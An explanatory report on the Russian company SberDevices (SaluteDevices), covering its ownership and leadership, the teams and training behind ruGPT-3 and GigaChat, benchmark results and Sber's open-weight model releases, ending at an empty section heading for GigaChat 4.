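# SberDevices: its leadership and the teams behind ruGPT-3 and GigaChat

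## What is SberDevices, and who has run it?

SberDevices is a Russian technology company that makes smart speakers, television boxes and voice assistants for Sber, the country's largest bank. Its engineers also helped train ruGPT-3, a Russian language model from 2020, and developed GigaChat, the chatbot and family of models that Sber launched in 2023. Sberbank adopted the shorter brand Sber in September 2020 for the bank and its related digital services. SberDevices's legal name is now SaluteDevices (ООО «СалютДевайсы», also written in English as SalyutDevaysy or SalutDevices), but the Russian press and the company's online shop still use SberDevices.

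It is hard to say who has run SberDevices, because the name has covered both a department of the bank and a limited company with its own director, and the people who spoke publicly for its assistants and models mostly held posts at the bank. Most of the evidence comes from job titles in press reports.

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It reads and writes in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. A million tokens come to an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 pages, according to CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026). The model calculates its predictions using numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, the developer runs the program over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts these numbers to bring the predictions closer to the words that actually follow. The GigaChat model of late 2023 had 29 billion parameters, according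 to HSE University's *Specialists from the HSE Institute of Education Confirm GigaChat's Erudition*.

Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run it on their own machines. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. Others release "open weights", which anyone can download, with or without the training data and code. Hipolito (2025) reported in *Sber unveils open-source AI suite for Russian language & media* that Sber did this with two GigaChat models in November 2025. Sber chose the MIT licence, a short standard text that permits commercial use and modification.

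### The company and its two names

The company directory page *Contacts, activities, address, websites, branches ООО "САЛЮТДЕВАЙСЫ"* (2025) lists the legal entity as registered on 2 October 2019 and active at an address in Moscow. Its main registered line of business is online retail, and its secondary activities include software development and the manufacture of computers and consumer electronics. The directory's financial entry of 29 September 2025 shows revenue of about 32 billion roubles and a net loss of about 3.1 billion.

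The public launch came almost a year after the registration. At an online conference on 24 September 2020, Sberbank announced its new brand and introduced Salute, a family of three virtual assistants that people could talk to on smartphones and other devices (ICT.Moscow, *Sberbank presented new services in the ecosystem*, 2020). The assistant called Sber had a broad outlook and a gentle sense of humour, Athena was well-read and aimed to make the user more effective, and Joy handled routine tasks. Sberbank's developers created them on the bank's supercomputer, Christofari. The bank also introduced SberBox, which plugs into a television, and SberPortal, a smart display with voice control and gesture recognition, and opened SmartMarket, a shop through which outside companies could teach the assistants new skills.

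TechRadar described SberDevices as a newly launched division of Sberbank in *One of the world's largest banks is taking on Apple and Amazon*. In the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Sberbank* entry, the company calls itself a "full-cycle IT company, part of the Sber ecosystem" that specialises in speech technology, AI and smart devices.

It is uncertain when the company became SaluteDevices. The directory lists the present name beside the 2019 registration date but doesn't show when the name changed. The new name was in use by 18 April 2023, when www1.ru's *"Sber" switches to laptops of its own production* (2023) gave both names in a story about 10,000 Chinese-made laptops that the company had supplied to the bank's offices. The change replaced the bank's brand with that of the assistants. Neither page gives a reason for it.

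It is even less clear who owns SberDevices. Western countries imposed blocking sanctions on Sberbank after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and on 17 May the bank sold a group of its digital businesses to New Opportunities, a joint-stock company only two months old. The bank described the sale as part of a strategy update. Experts cited by The Moscow Times (2022) saw it as an attempt to shield the services from sanctions, as did the lawyer quoted in Maxima Legal's *Maxim Ali analysed Sber's anti-sanctions actions for Telesputnik*. A Reuters report, Metro US's *Russia's Sberbank divests some non-core assets*, does not include SberDevices among the businesses the bank said it no longer owned: the Okko online cinema, the Zvuk music service, SberCloud, the checkout-terminal maker Evotor and the Speech Technology Center, a biometrics developer.

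Later reports nevertheless describe the company as outside the bank. In September 2024, www1.ru's *Интерактивные панели, экраны и комплекты для видеосвязи* (2024) called it "a Sber partner", and Alabuga's undated *SEZ Novgorodskaya starts production of SberSmart TVs* called it a "partner-company". By 25 September 2026, CNews' *Отечественный производитель умных колонок трясет миллиарды с гигантского российского ритейлера* (2026) was calling it a former subsidiary that still develops all of the bank's smart devices. These reports suggest that Sberbank gave up formal ownership between May 2022 and September 2024. The May 2022 date is less certain because the bank's list covered only "some" assets. None of the reports names a new owner or connects the renaming with sanctions.

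### Kruglov, Malezhin and Filippov

Konstantin Kruglov was chief executive of SberDevices when he presented the Salute assistants in 2020. He had joined Sberbank in 2019 after working at the investment bank Troika Dialog, Deutsche Bank, the online bank Tinkoff and the internet company Yandex. Sberbank later made him a senior vice-president. According to the undated notice of that promotion on emergingmarkets.me, he was chief executive of "the SberDevices department of Sberbank's technology division" and would continue to oversee AI for speech, written language, face and voice recognition, and virtual assistants. These responsibilities partly explain why a maker of speakers and set-top boxes came to work on language models, since an assistant has to turn speech into text, interpret it and compose an answer. The date of Kruglov's departure is unknown.

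Maxim Malezhin has been general director of the limited company, SaluteDevices, since its foundation in 2019, according to CNews' *Таинственная «дочка» SberDevices массово нанимает сотрудников, чтобы управлять фабриками в Китае* (2026). He was previously an executive director in Sberbank's Technology block ("block" is Sber's word for a major division). The general director of a Russian limited company is the officer who legally acts for it. If CNews has the dates right, Malezhin held that office throughout Kruglov's time as chief executive. Most likely, Kruglov ran the products and research from inside the bank while Malezhin headed the legal entity, though no account says this explicitly.

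Denis Filippov was never general director of SberDevices, since Malezhin held that post without a break, but he may have taken over Kruglov's role within the bank. HSE University gives him a title only at Sberbank, where in late 2023 he was vice-president for "Salyut Digital Surfaces", presumably the devices and apps through which people reach the assistants. He was in charge of the assistants, and he also presented GigaChat in its first year. At the 2023 AI Journey, Sber's annual AI conference, he announced that the model had passed Russia's school-leaving examination in social studies with 67 points, against a minimum of 45 for university applicants and an average of 56.4. The date of his departure, if he has left, is also unknown.

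Malezhin's company was working on hardware in 2026. CNews found that it was recruiting quality-control and project managers for a subsidiary in Shenzhen, Shibei Technology, to supervise production at Chinese factories; Malezhin also represents Shibei. In the same month, SberDevices was suing the electronics retailer M.Video for 6.64 billion roubles, and neither side disclosed why. Shibei's description of its business mentions AI and speech recognition, so the group may not have given up such work.

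### The executives above the company

Herman Gref is Sberbank's chief executive and chairman of its executive board, according to FX News Group's *Lev Khasis to step down from Sberbank Exec Board*. Under Gref, David Rafalovsky, head of the Technology block from August 2018, was the executive most directly responsible for SberDevices in its first years. Rafalovsky came to Sberbank in 2017 from the American bank Citigroup, where he had spent twenty years and risen from application architect to managing director, according to PLUSworld's *Sberbank Executive VP David Rafalovsky resigns* (2022). He oversaw the building of Christofari in 2019, and at the Salute launch he invited outside companies to build skills for the assistants. In November 2021 he announced a Sber research centre in Berlin.

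On 28 February 2022, four days after the invasion began, ICT.Moscow reported his departure in *Head of the Sberbank's IT Department David Rafalovsky Leaves the Company* (2022). The bank declined to comment, and his biography had disappeared from its website by the next day.

Other senior people left that spring. Lev Khasis, first deputy chairman of the executive board, who was behind much of Sber's technological overhaul since 2013, left earlier than he had arranged. On 16 May the bank announced that Andrey Shemetov, a senior vice-president in corporate and investment business, had gone. *Another Sberbank executive leaves the sanctioned Russian lender* (2022), a Reuters report published by Euronews, listed Shemetov, Khasis and Rafalovsky among executives who left after Russia sent troops into Ukraine, but also quoted a source close to the bank who thought Shemetov had made his decision long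 before. A day later three more left: Alexandra Buriko, the chief financial officer, Sergei Maltsev, a deputy chairman, and Natalya Alymova, a member of the executive board. According to Interfax's *CFO Alexandra Buriko leaving Sberbank* (2022), the bank attributed these departures to a change of management model and an updated strategy. The bank gave no public reason for Rafalovsky's exit, and the timing alone doesn't show why he left.

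Alexey Poddubny, until then vice-president for technological development, became acting head of the Technology block. His remit, the clearest surviving evidence of where SberDevices stood in the hierarchy, covered the bank's own digitalisation, the SberCloud business, Christofari, the Platform V software platform and the "creation of smart assistants of SberDevices", according to ICT.Moscow's *Sberbank, New Cloud Technologies and Rostec's National Center of Informatization* (10 March 2022).

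It is unknown how long Poddubny stayed in charge. The next head on record is Kirill Menshov, who left the state-controlled telecoms company Rostelecom in May 2024 to take the post. Menshov studied robotics at the Bauman university in Moscow and, according to Startup Village's *Kirill Menshov*, began in 2003 as a support engineer for billing systems at the software firm CBOSS. He later worked at the mobile operator Yota and the financial group Otkritie, and ran IT at Rostelecom from 2017. Interfax's *Rostelecom senior VP Menshov to move to similar position at Sberbank* (2024) does not name a predecessor or mention SberDevices among his new duties.

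Menshov still headed the block in June 2026, when Коммерсантъ interviewed him for *Мы активно переходим на агентное кодирование* (2026) about the bank's move to letting AI agents write code. He also chairs the Council on Generative Software Development, an industry body. At the 2026 AI Journey conference, he was among the first to sign its manifesto on how engineers and AI agents should divide their work. ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026) lists him as a senior vice-president.

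Andrey Belevtsev, also a senior vice-president, heads Technology Development, a separate block from Technology. He, rather than Menshov, spoke for Sber when it published the GigaChat weights in November 2025. He still held the post on 16 October 2026, when В городе N's *Андрей Белевцев* (2026) reported his remark that hardly an engineer at Sber now works without generative AI. Because the Technology block was in charge of SberDevices' assistants in 2022 and Belevtsev was presenting the models three years later, responsibility for the models may have moved between the two blocks. The reports contain no date for such a move or for the start of Belevtsev's tenure.

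### The generative AI division of 2025

On 30 October 2025 Sberbank announced a separate unit for generative AI and put Anton Frolov, who came from outside the bank, in charge. Frolov had worked on Yandex's translation and search services from 2014. In 2018 he joined Zen, Yandex's content-recommendation service, where he rose from chief technology officer to chief executive within three years. The social-media group VK bought Zen in 2022. Frolov became VK's vice-president for AI, content and recommendation services in 2023 and its chief technology officer in March 2025, a job he held for about seven months, as Interfax's *VK appoints vice president for AI Frolov as chief technology officer* (2025) reported.

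Interfax's *Sberbank creating unit for developing generative AI* (2025) describes Frolov's responsibility at Sberbank as the "technological foundation" of generative AI, meaning platforms and models. He also speaks for the consumer product. When GigaChat gained a long-term memory for facts about its users, he was the executive quoted in www1.ru's *GigaChat Started Remembering Users*, and he expected generative AI to bring Sber an economic effect of 100 billion roubles in 2026.

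Frolov was still in post on 9 October 2026. In *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*, Фещук (2026) gives Frolov's title as senior vice-president and head of the block "Развитие генеративного ИИ" (Generative AI Development). In that interview, Frolov estimated that Russian models trail Chinese ones by about six months and the best American ones by about twelve, and he blamed the gap on limited access to advanced chips.

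| Person | Post | Dates on record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herman Gref | Chief executive of Sberbank and chairman of its executive board | In post in 2022 | FX News Group |
| Maxim Malezhin | General director of SberDevices / SaluteDevices | 2019; in post September 2026 | CNews |
| Konstantin Kruglov | Chief executive of SberDevices; later also senior vice-president of the bank | In post September 2020; end unknown | ICT.Moscow, emergingmarkets.me |
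| Denis Filippov | Vice-president of the bank for Salute digital surfaces | In post late 2023; start and end unknown | HSE University |
| David Rafalovsky | Head of the Technology block | August 2018 to February 2022 | ICT.Moscow |
| Alexey Poddubny | Acting head of the Technology block | From March 2022; end unknown | ICT.Moscow |
| Kirill Menshov | Head of the Technology block | From May 2024; in post June 2026 | Interfax, Коммерсантъ |
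| Andrey Belevtsev | Head of Technology Development | In post November 2025 and October 2026; start unknown | Hipolito, В городе N |
| Anton Frolov | Head of Generative AI Development | Announced 30 October 2025; in post October 2026 | Interfax, Фещук |

It is unclear whether the people who build GigaChat moved from SaluteDevices into Frolov's division. The bank announced the "separation of this area into a separate unit", which sounds as if an existing team was split off, but it did not say where that team had been before, and it mentioned neither SaluteDevices nor any transfer of staff. Belevtsev still appeared for the GigaChat release three weeks later, which could mean that a handover was under way or that he and Frolov had a lasting division of duties.

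The evidence from late 2026 is also mixed. Sberbank's representatives told CNews about GigaChat 4 that November, which fits with the bank having taken over the work, but CNews's product directory still listed GigaChat under SaluteDevices. A directory can easily be out of date after a reorganisation, so the listing is weak evidence against the bank's statements. A dated staff list or a job advertisement naming the employer would be better evidence than either.

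## Who built ruGPT-3, and what did they release?

Sberbank and SberDevices built ruGPT-3 in 2020 as a Russian counterpart to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had introduced that year. Sberbank's management allotted the computing time and three units shared the work, according to the bank's blog post *Sber has released the Russian-language model GPT-3 Large with 760 million parameters*, which circulates in English translation.

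SberDevices' Department of Experimental Machine Learning Systems led the company's side of the project. Sberbank.AI, a research unit inside the bank, contributed its AGI NLP (artificial general intelligence and natural language processing) team. That team helped collect the training text, did much of the cleaning, removed duplicates and prepared the validation and test sets. SberCloud, the bank's cloud business, maintained the Christofari supercomputer and helped set up the training software on it.

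### The people

Sberbank's post credits teams, not individuals, so the names have to come from other sources. The best evidence for Sergei Markov's involvement is a late 2021 interview, Serokell's *How Sber Built ruDALL-E*, which introduces him as chief of the experimental machine learning systems department at SberDevices. Markov said that much the same team that built ruDALL-E, an image generator, had made ruGPT-3. He probably headed the department in 2020 as well, though the interview doesn't give his start date.

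Markov has since held several research posts at Sber. Sber's undated page *Machine Learning R&D Department* lists him as the department's managing director. *GIGA R&D DAY*, prog.world's account of a 2024 SberDevices conference, describes him as managing the GigaChat research programme. By December 2025 he was Sberbank's director for the development of AI technologies, in charge of research on GigaChat and the image generator Kandinsky, according to *Эпоха разумных систем* (2025), an interview in a Belarusian science journal. The journal also credits him with writing the chess program SmarThink.

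Dmitry Zmitrovich has the clearest link to a particular model. *rugpt3large_based_on_gpt2*, the model card (the descriptive page published with the weights) for the 760-million-parameter version, attributes the training to SberDevices. It lists Zmitrovich as the only author and as a member of the "NLP core" research team.

Tatiana Shavrina, a computational linguist, probably led the bank's half of the project. She calls herself team leader of ruGPT-3 on her personal page, and she led the AGI NLP team at Sberbank, according to an undated speaker biography on Underline, a site for conference recordings. She had also created two large collections of Russian text that the builders used, Taiga and the 33-billion-word Omnia Russica. From 2021 she directed research projects at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI).

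Anton Emelyanov made 124 of the 137 changes recorded in the project's public code repository on GitHub, Shavrina made 11 and Oleg Shlyazhko made 2, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Russian GPT3 models*. These counts show who published and maintained the code, but they are weaker evidence of who trained the models.

*A Family of Pretrained Transformer Language Models for Russian* (Zmitrovich et al., 2023), presented at a conference in Turin in May 2024, provides a longer list of names. Ten of its thirteen authors gave SaluteDevices as their affiliation: Zmitrovich, Alexander Abramov, Andrey Kalmykov, Maria Tikhonova, Danil Astafurov, Mark Baushenko, Artem Snegirev, Vitalii Kadulin, Markov and Alena Fenogenova. The other three, Ekaterina Taktasheva, Vladislav Mikhailov and Shavrina, had moved to universities or institutes but had done the work "while at SaluteDevices". This seems to conflict with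 the biography that places Shavrina at the bank. She may have changed employer within the group, or the paper may have used the company's name for everyone involved.

The paper covers thirteen models developed over several years, only three of them ruGPT-3 models, and it omits Emelyanov and Shlyazhko, so its list of thirteen authors is not a reliable guide to who built ruGPT-3. Fenogenova, the last-named and corresponding author, published studies in 2021 that used or discussed ruGPT-3, but no source gives her role in the 2020 training.

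### The training text

The team's first corpus exceeded 600 gigabytes. It included a large collection of Russian literature, the Russian and English Wikipedias, news and question-and-answer sites, public sections of the discussion site Pikabu, and the Omnia Russica corpus. The team added code from GitHub and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow to see whether the model could write software. About 90% of the corpus was Russian, whereas OpenAI's was 93% English.

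Later accounts give smaller figures. Zmitrovich and colleagues put the ruGPT-3 corpus at 450 gigabytes and list encyclopedia articles, news, books and general web pages, but don't mention code. They may have measured it after further filtering, or described a later version. In *Ключевые тренды в области ИИ*, slides from his time as managing director of Sber AI, Andrey Chertok gives a corpus of 201 gigabytes and a model with 12 layers and about 670 million parameters. The published 760-million-parameter model has 24 layers, so the slides most likely describe an earlier attempt. Chertok's first use for it was drafting replies to managers' emails, from a curt approval to a request for colleagues' opinions.

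### How the training worked

The model had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. It first trained on the whole corpus, about 80 billion tokens, three times, in sequences of up to 1,024 tokens. A fourth pass used sequences of 2,048 tokens so that the model could take more preceding text into account.

The three main training passes for the 760-million-parameter model took about 14 days on 128 Nvidia V100 processors, according to Zmitrovich's model card, and the fourth took a few more days on 16. The Christofari supercomputer had 1,200 of these processors, 16 in each of its 75 machines, so the main run used roughly a tenth of them. Other Sber teams were using Christofari for speech and image recognition at the same time.

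Zmitrovich and colleagues differ from the model card in giving 80 billion as the total number of tokens the model saw, repeats included. The model card is more likely to be right. If the 80 billion covered all four passes, each pass would be 20 billion tokens, and the 450 gigabytes of text would average about 22 bytes per token. A Cyrillic letter normally takes two bytes, so the average token would be about 11 letters long, which is far too long for a vocabulary of words and pieces of words. With 80 billion tokens in each pass, the average is a plausible three letters.

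The team trained two versions of its 760-million-parameter model that used attention differently. Attention is the step in which a model calculates how much weight to give each earlier token when processing the current one. With dense attention, each token can use every earlier token. The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length from 1,024 tokens to 2,048 makes this step require about four times as much computation. Sparse attention limits each token to some of the earlier ones, which saves computation but may miss a relevant word.

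OpenAI had written that GPT-3 alternated dense and sparse layers but hadn't given their exact order. SberDevices therefore trained one model with alternating layers and another with only dense layers. The dense model cost more to train but used its full predictive ability, and the researchers wanted to measure how much less accurate the faster designs were. The repository gives only one accuracy figure for a 760-million-parameter model, so it doesn't show how the two compare.

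That figure is a perplexity of 13.6 on text held back for testing. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next. For a test text of N tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually appeared, the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all N tokens)

A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, and a model that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,000. A score of 13.6 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 13.6 equally likely tokens, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 7%. Perplexities are comparable only between models that share a vocabulary and a test text, so this score is of little use for comparing ruGPT-3 with OpenAI's models.

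The family later gained a smaller model and a larger one, XL. XL has 1.3 billion parameters, according to evilfreelancer's *ruGPT-3 XL 8k*, the page for a third-party adaptation. It used sparse attention, and the team trained it for four passes on sequences of 512 tokens, then for a last pass at 2,048. The table combines the repository's figures with parameter counts from the paper and from evilfreelancer.

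| Model | Parameters | Training time | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 125 million | About a week on 32 processors | Not given |
| Medium | 355 million | About 16 days on 64 processors | 17.4 |
| Large | 760 million | About 14 days on 128, then a few days on 16 | 13.6 |
| XL | 1.3 billion | About 10 days on 256 processors | 12.05 |

### What "GPT-3" meant in the name

"GPT-3" in the name refers to the design. OpenAI had described eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion, and the largest became famous. Sber followed the published description of the smaller sizes and trained its own weights, using code written for the older GPT-2. OpenAI's largest model had about 230 times as many parameters as ruGPT-3 Large and 135 times as many as XL. Sber estimated in its post that training a 175-billion-parameter model on a single V100 would take almost 500 years, and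 that renting the hardware would cost more than a billion roubles. Even ruGPT-3.5, the later model on which Sber based GigaChat, had only 13 billion parameters, according to prog.world's *Sber opened access to the ruGPT-3.5 model*.

The difference in size matters for judging what the model could do. The repository's sample output continues a sentence about Alexander Pushkin with his correct year of birth, 1799, but then says both his parents were serfs, though he came from the nobility. On Russian SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, Large averaged 50.5 out of 100 without any training on the tasks, against 81.1 for people. It did worse on MERA, a newer Russian benchmark of knowledge, reasoning and ethics. MERA's *ruGPT-3-large* (2024) records an overall score of 0.193 out of 1 for an incomplete set of answers, and 24.5% on a four-option knowledge test, about the same as guessing.

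### What Sber released

Sber published the first three models, Medium and the two versions of Large, for "AI 4 Humanities: ruGPT-3", a competition Sberbank.AI ran as part of the 2020 AI Journey. Adult entrants had to use ruGPT-3 to build a prototype for a business or social problem of their choice. Junior entrants used the model to generate essays on set topics in Russian, literature, history and social studies, at the level of the school-leaving examination.

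Anyone could download the weights. The repository also includes example programs for generating text and for fine-tuning (training a finished model further on one's own material). It links to the scripts that SberDevices used to train Medium and Large. Outside programmers contributed improvements. Markov told Serokell that one, received in October 2021, made text generation up to ten times faster, and that his team had adopted it for ruGPT-3.

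Sber described the sources of the training corpus, several of which were already public, but did not release the cleaned and combined text in either the post or the repository. Outsiders could therefore run and modify the models but not repeat the training exactly.

The repository carries the Apache 2.0 licence, while Zmitrovich and colleagues state that Small, Medium and Large were released under the MIT licence. Both licences allow commercial use and modification. XL is not among the thirteen models in their paper, so their statement about the MIT licence doesn't cover it.

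The GitHub account that holds the repository is now called "AI Forever", though the installation instructions still point to "sberbank-ai". The account's profile lists its location as Armenia and its owner as a non-profit organisation with members from all over the world. It includes no explanation for the name change.

### ruGPT-3 in the Salute assistants

In 2020, SberDevices' assistant Joy already used a version of GPT-2, trained on Russian literature and dialogues, to make small talk. A second program picked the most interesting of several candidate replies, and safeguards handled sensitive questions.

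In November 2021 the company moved its assistants Joy and Athena to the 760-million-parameter ruGPT-3, as Voicebot reported in *Sber Switches Salute Voice Assistants to Russian GPT-3 Model* (2021). It trained the model separately for each. The third assistant, Sber, kept a different algorithm. Joy and Athena could now hold longer conversations on most subjects. For example, they might ask a viewer who wanted a film to choose first between a Norwegian forest and the Mediterranean. Konstantin Kruglov, then chief executive of SberDevices, said that models like ruGPT-3 helped the assistants develop "emotional intelligence".

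## Who built GigaChat, and which versions can anyone download?

Engineers at SaluteDevices built the first GigaChat by further training ruGPT-3.5, a successor to the ruGPT-3 models, to answer requests. The base model has 13 billion parameters, ten times as many as ruGPT-3 XL. Sber opened the chatbot to a closed group of testers in April 2023. Later that year, Sber published the weights of ruGPT-3.5 under the MIT licence, but the release did not include the further training that produced GigaChat.

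For the next two years Sber published little that could compete with its own service. In November 2025 it began releasing its flagship models too, and a year later anyone could download GigaChat 4, its newest and largest model.

### The people who built it

*GigaChat Family* (2025), the GigaChat team's paper about the open model GigaChat-A3B, has the fullest list of names. The team gives its affiliation as SaluteDevices and credits 33 people by task. Fedor Minkin is the only one listed under administration and supervision, and his email is the paper's contact address. Alena Fenogenova, who co-wrote the earlier paper on Sber's Russian models, supervised and coordinated the research.

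Gregory Leleytner, Evgenii Kosarev and Valentin Mamedov ran the pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to continue text. Five others prepared the text for it. The largest group, fifteen people, prepared data for fine-tuning the model to follow requests. Fenogenova, Emil Shakirov, Daniil Smirnov and Artem Orlov handled evaluation, and Shakirov and Smirnov also helped train the model.

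The paper also thanks Sergei Markov and his research department for their help early in the project, and Andrey Belevtsev, the bank's head of Technology Development, for "strategic guidance". This suggests that Belevtsev had some influence over GigaChat before he presented its weights in November 2025, but it is weak evidence that he took part in daily decisions.

Valery Ternovsky and Alexander Kapitanov presented the research programme at GIGA R&D DAY, SberDevices' 2024 conference. Neither is among the paper's 33 contributors, so they may have worked on other parts of the programme.

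It is unclear who leads the technical work now. Anton Frolov heads the division responsible for generative AI, but the published descriptions of the 2026 models credit a team without naming its members. ITWeb's report on the November 2026 launch of GigaChat 4 doesn't name a presenter. Minkin's role is documented only for 2025.

### How GigaChat-A3B works

GigaChat-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer of a language model, after the attention step, a second network processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token passes through the whole of that second network. A mixture-of-experts model has many smaller networks in its place, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and picks a few. Some designs also have shared experts, which process every token. If x is the set of numbers that represents the token at that point, the output is:

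output = the sum of S(x) over the shared experts + the sum of g(x) × E(x) over the chosen experts

Here S and E are the calculations that the experts perform, and g is the router's score for each chosen expert.

A3B has 28 layers and 20 billion parameters. Each layer after the first has 64 experts for the router to choose from and 2 shared ones. About 3.3 billion parameters, or 16.5%, are active for each token.

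In the team's experiments, this design trained twice as fast as dense models such as Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and its response time was 40% shorter. The comparison doesn't cover memory use. All 20 billion parameters have to stay loaded, two and a half times as many as for Llama, because the model may use any of the experts for the next token.

The main pre-training covered 9.5 trillion tokens, including repeats. Although the team designed the family for Russian, only 26% of the web text was Russian and 64% was English. The ruGPT-3 corpus had been about 90% Russian. The team tried more than a hundred ways of dividing text into tokens and chose one that handled Cyrillic words and program code efficiently.

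For version 1.5 the team changed a method called direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one good and one bad. Let r be the logarithm of how much more likely the model makes an answer than a frozen earlier copy does. The standard method minimises this quantity:

loss = −ln σ(β × (r of the good answer − r of the bad answer))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so training can reduce it by making both less likely, as long as the bad one falls further. The team found that this led to instability and to invented facts, so it gave the good and bad answers separate values of β and added a term to keep the good answer likely.

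The effect on test scores was mixed. HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, rose from 0.329 to 0.378, but the MATH score fell from 0.462 to 0.393. The paper compares version 1.5 with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, a dense model with 7 billion parameters, and with GigaChat 2 MAX, Sber's best model at the time:

| Test | A3B 1.5 (open) | Qwen 2.5 7B (open) | GigaChat 2 MAX (service only) |
|---|---|---|---|
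| HumanEval (programming) | 0.378 | 0.854 | 0.871 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.393 | 0.704 | 0.773 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.433 | 0.819 | 0.899 |
| MMLU in Russian (general knowledge) | 0.600 | 0.632 | 0.805 |
| RUBQ (factual questions in Russian) | 0.688 | 0.373 | 0.723 |

A3B did much better than Qwen on Russian facts but much worse on programming. The team attributed the gaps in programming and mathematics to A3B's small number of active parameters. The training mix may also have contributed, since code made up only 4% of the fine-tuning examples.

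In early 2025, GigaChat 2 MAX and the then-current Lite and Pro models were available only through Sber's website, its Telegram bot or a paid API. The models whose weights Sber had released for download were much weaker. On the Russian benchmark MERA, the first A3B chat model scored 0.512 and ruGPT-3.5 scored 0.213, compared with 0.67 for GigaChat 2 MAX.

### The open releases

Sber publishes its weights through the ai-sage account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A model's total parameters determine how much memory it takes up, while its active parameters largely determine how much computing each token needs.

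| Model | Published | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ruGPT-3.5 | 2023 | 13 billion | 13 billion | 100% | MIT |
| GigaChat-A3B | December 2024 | 20 billion | 3.3 billion | 16.5% | MIT |
| GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | November 2025 | 702 billion | 36 billion | 5.1% | MIT |
| GigaChat 3 Lightning | November 2025 | 10 billion | 1.8 billion | 18% | MIT |
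| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | March 2026 | 702 billion | 36 billion | 5.1% | MIT |
| GigaChat 3.1 Lightning | Spring 2026 | 10 billion | 1.8 billion | 18% | Unconfirmed |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | July 2026 | 432 billion | 28 billion | 6.5% | MIT |
| GigaChat 3.1 Audio | July 2026 | 10 billion | 1.8 billion | 18% | Unconfirmed |
| GigaChat 4 | November 2026 | 708 billion | 41 billion | 5.8% | MIT |
| GigaChat 4 37B | November 2026 | 37 billion | 4 billion | 10.8% | Non-commercial, for individuals |

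The A3B date comes from the upload history in ai-sage's *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct-bf16*. Version 1.5 had followed by 2025. The server-rental firm immers.cloud dates the first Ultra model to 19 November 2025 (*gigachat3 702b a36b preview*) and its successor to 21 March 2026 (*GigaChat3.1-702B-A36B*). The audio model builds on 3.1 Lightning and takes speech directly as input, according to ai-sage's *GigaChat Audio 10B (A1.8B)*. The evidence for 3.5 Ultra's MIT licence is a Telegram post, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra Publicly Released*.

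GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview was 35 times the size of A3B. Its developers took its main design features from V3, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, but trained their own weights from scratch, according to the project page *GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview (702B-A36B)*. They reported a MERA score of 0.683, which put it first on the benchmark and slightly above GigaChat 2 MAX. It was the first of Sber's open-weight models to match the company's best service model.

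Few people have the hardware for a model of that size. ai-sage's *GigaChat3* (2025) shows about 4,000 recent downloads of Lightning and about 600 of Ultra Preview.

Sber usually calls these releases "open source", a term that is too broad if it implies that others could rebuild the models. *GigaChat Family* acknowledges that the training datasets are closed and that outsiders can't replicate the results for the service models. Some later releases also include the base model and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intermediate points in training. Researchers can use the checkpoints to study how a model changes as it learns, even without the data.

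### What changed in GigaChat 3.5

Sber launched GigaChat 3.5 Ultra for both users of its assistant and developers on 6 July 2026, Ведомости reported in *«Сбер» представил новую флагманскую ИИ-модель GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* (2026). The model has 38% fewer parameters than 3.1 Ultra. According to the Telegram post, more than 1,500 experiments went into the new training method.

The main change in GigaChat 3.5 was to attention. A model with ordinary attention stores numbers for every token it has read in a KV cache, and reads the whole cache for each new token. Long documents therefore use a lot of memory and slow the model down. GigaChat 3.1 already compressed the cache with multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek technique. In 3.5, the team kept that technique in some layers and used Gated DeltaNet, a type of linear attention, in the others.

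A linear-attention layer has a memory that stays the same size however long the text becomes. At each token, the layer fades some of the old contents and writes in new ones. This can lose details, so the remaining layers still keep a record of every token. According to the model card, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, the cache per token shrank to about a quarter and the model generated text about 20% faster.

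The team also had to keep the new design stable in training. Large models tend to send much of their signal through a single token or feature to keep their numbers in range, and this can add noise. The team added adjustable gates to GigaChat 3.5 that multiply each feature by 2σ(z), where z is a number the model learns to set. When training starts, z is close to 0 and σ(z) is close to 0.5, so each gate multiplies by about 1 and barely changes the signal. Without the factor of 2, each gate would initially halve the signal.

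Two extra heads predict the tokens after the next one. The model then checks these predictions together and keeps the correct ones. With one extra head, it can produce at most two tokens per step, and the measured speed-up was about 1.5 times. With two, it can produce up to three, and the speed-up reached 2.2 times.

The team also added a final stage of online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The developers credit this stage with 3.5's better instruction-following and its gains in head-to-head comparisons.

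In Sber's tests, the average score over 15 benchmarks rose from 46.2 for 3.1 Ultra to 60.1, just below the 61.0 it measured for DeepSeek V3.2. The score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well a model fixes real software bugs, rose from 8.6% to 42.6%, but the score on MERA fell from 71.2 to 67.3.

The Telegram post also reports a 68.7% average win rate against OpenAI's GPT-5, with another language model as the judge. That result is less impressive given that DeepSeek V3.2 averages about 68% in the same four comparisons on the model card. The judge's preferences are also weak evidence of which model is better at difficult work.

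### GigaChat 4

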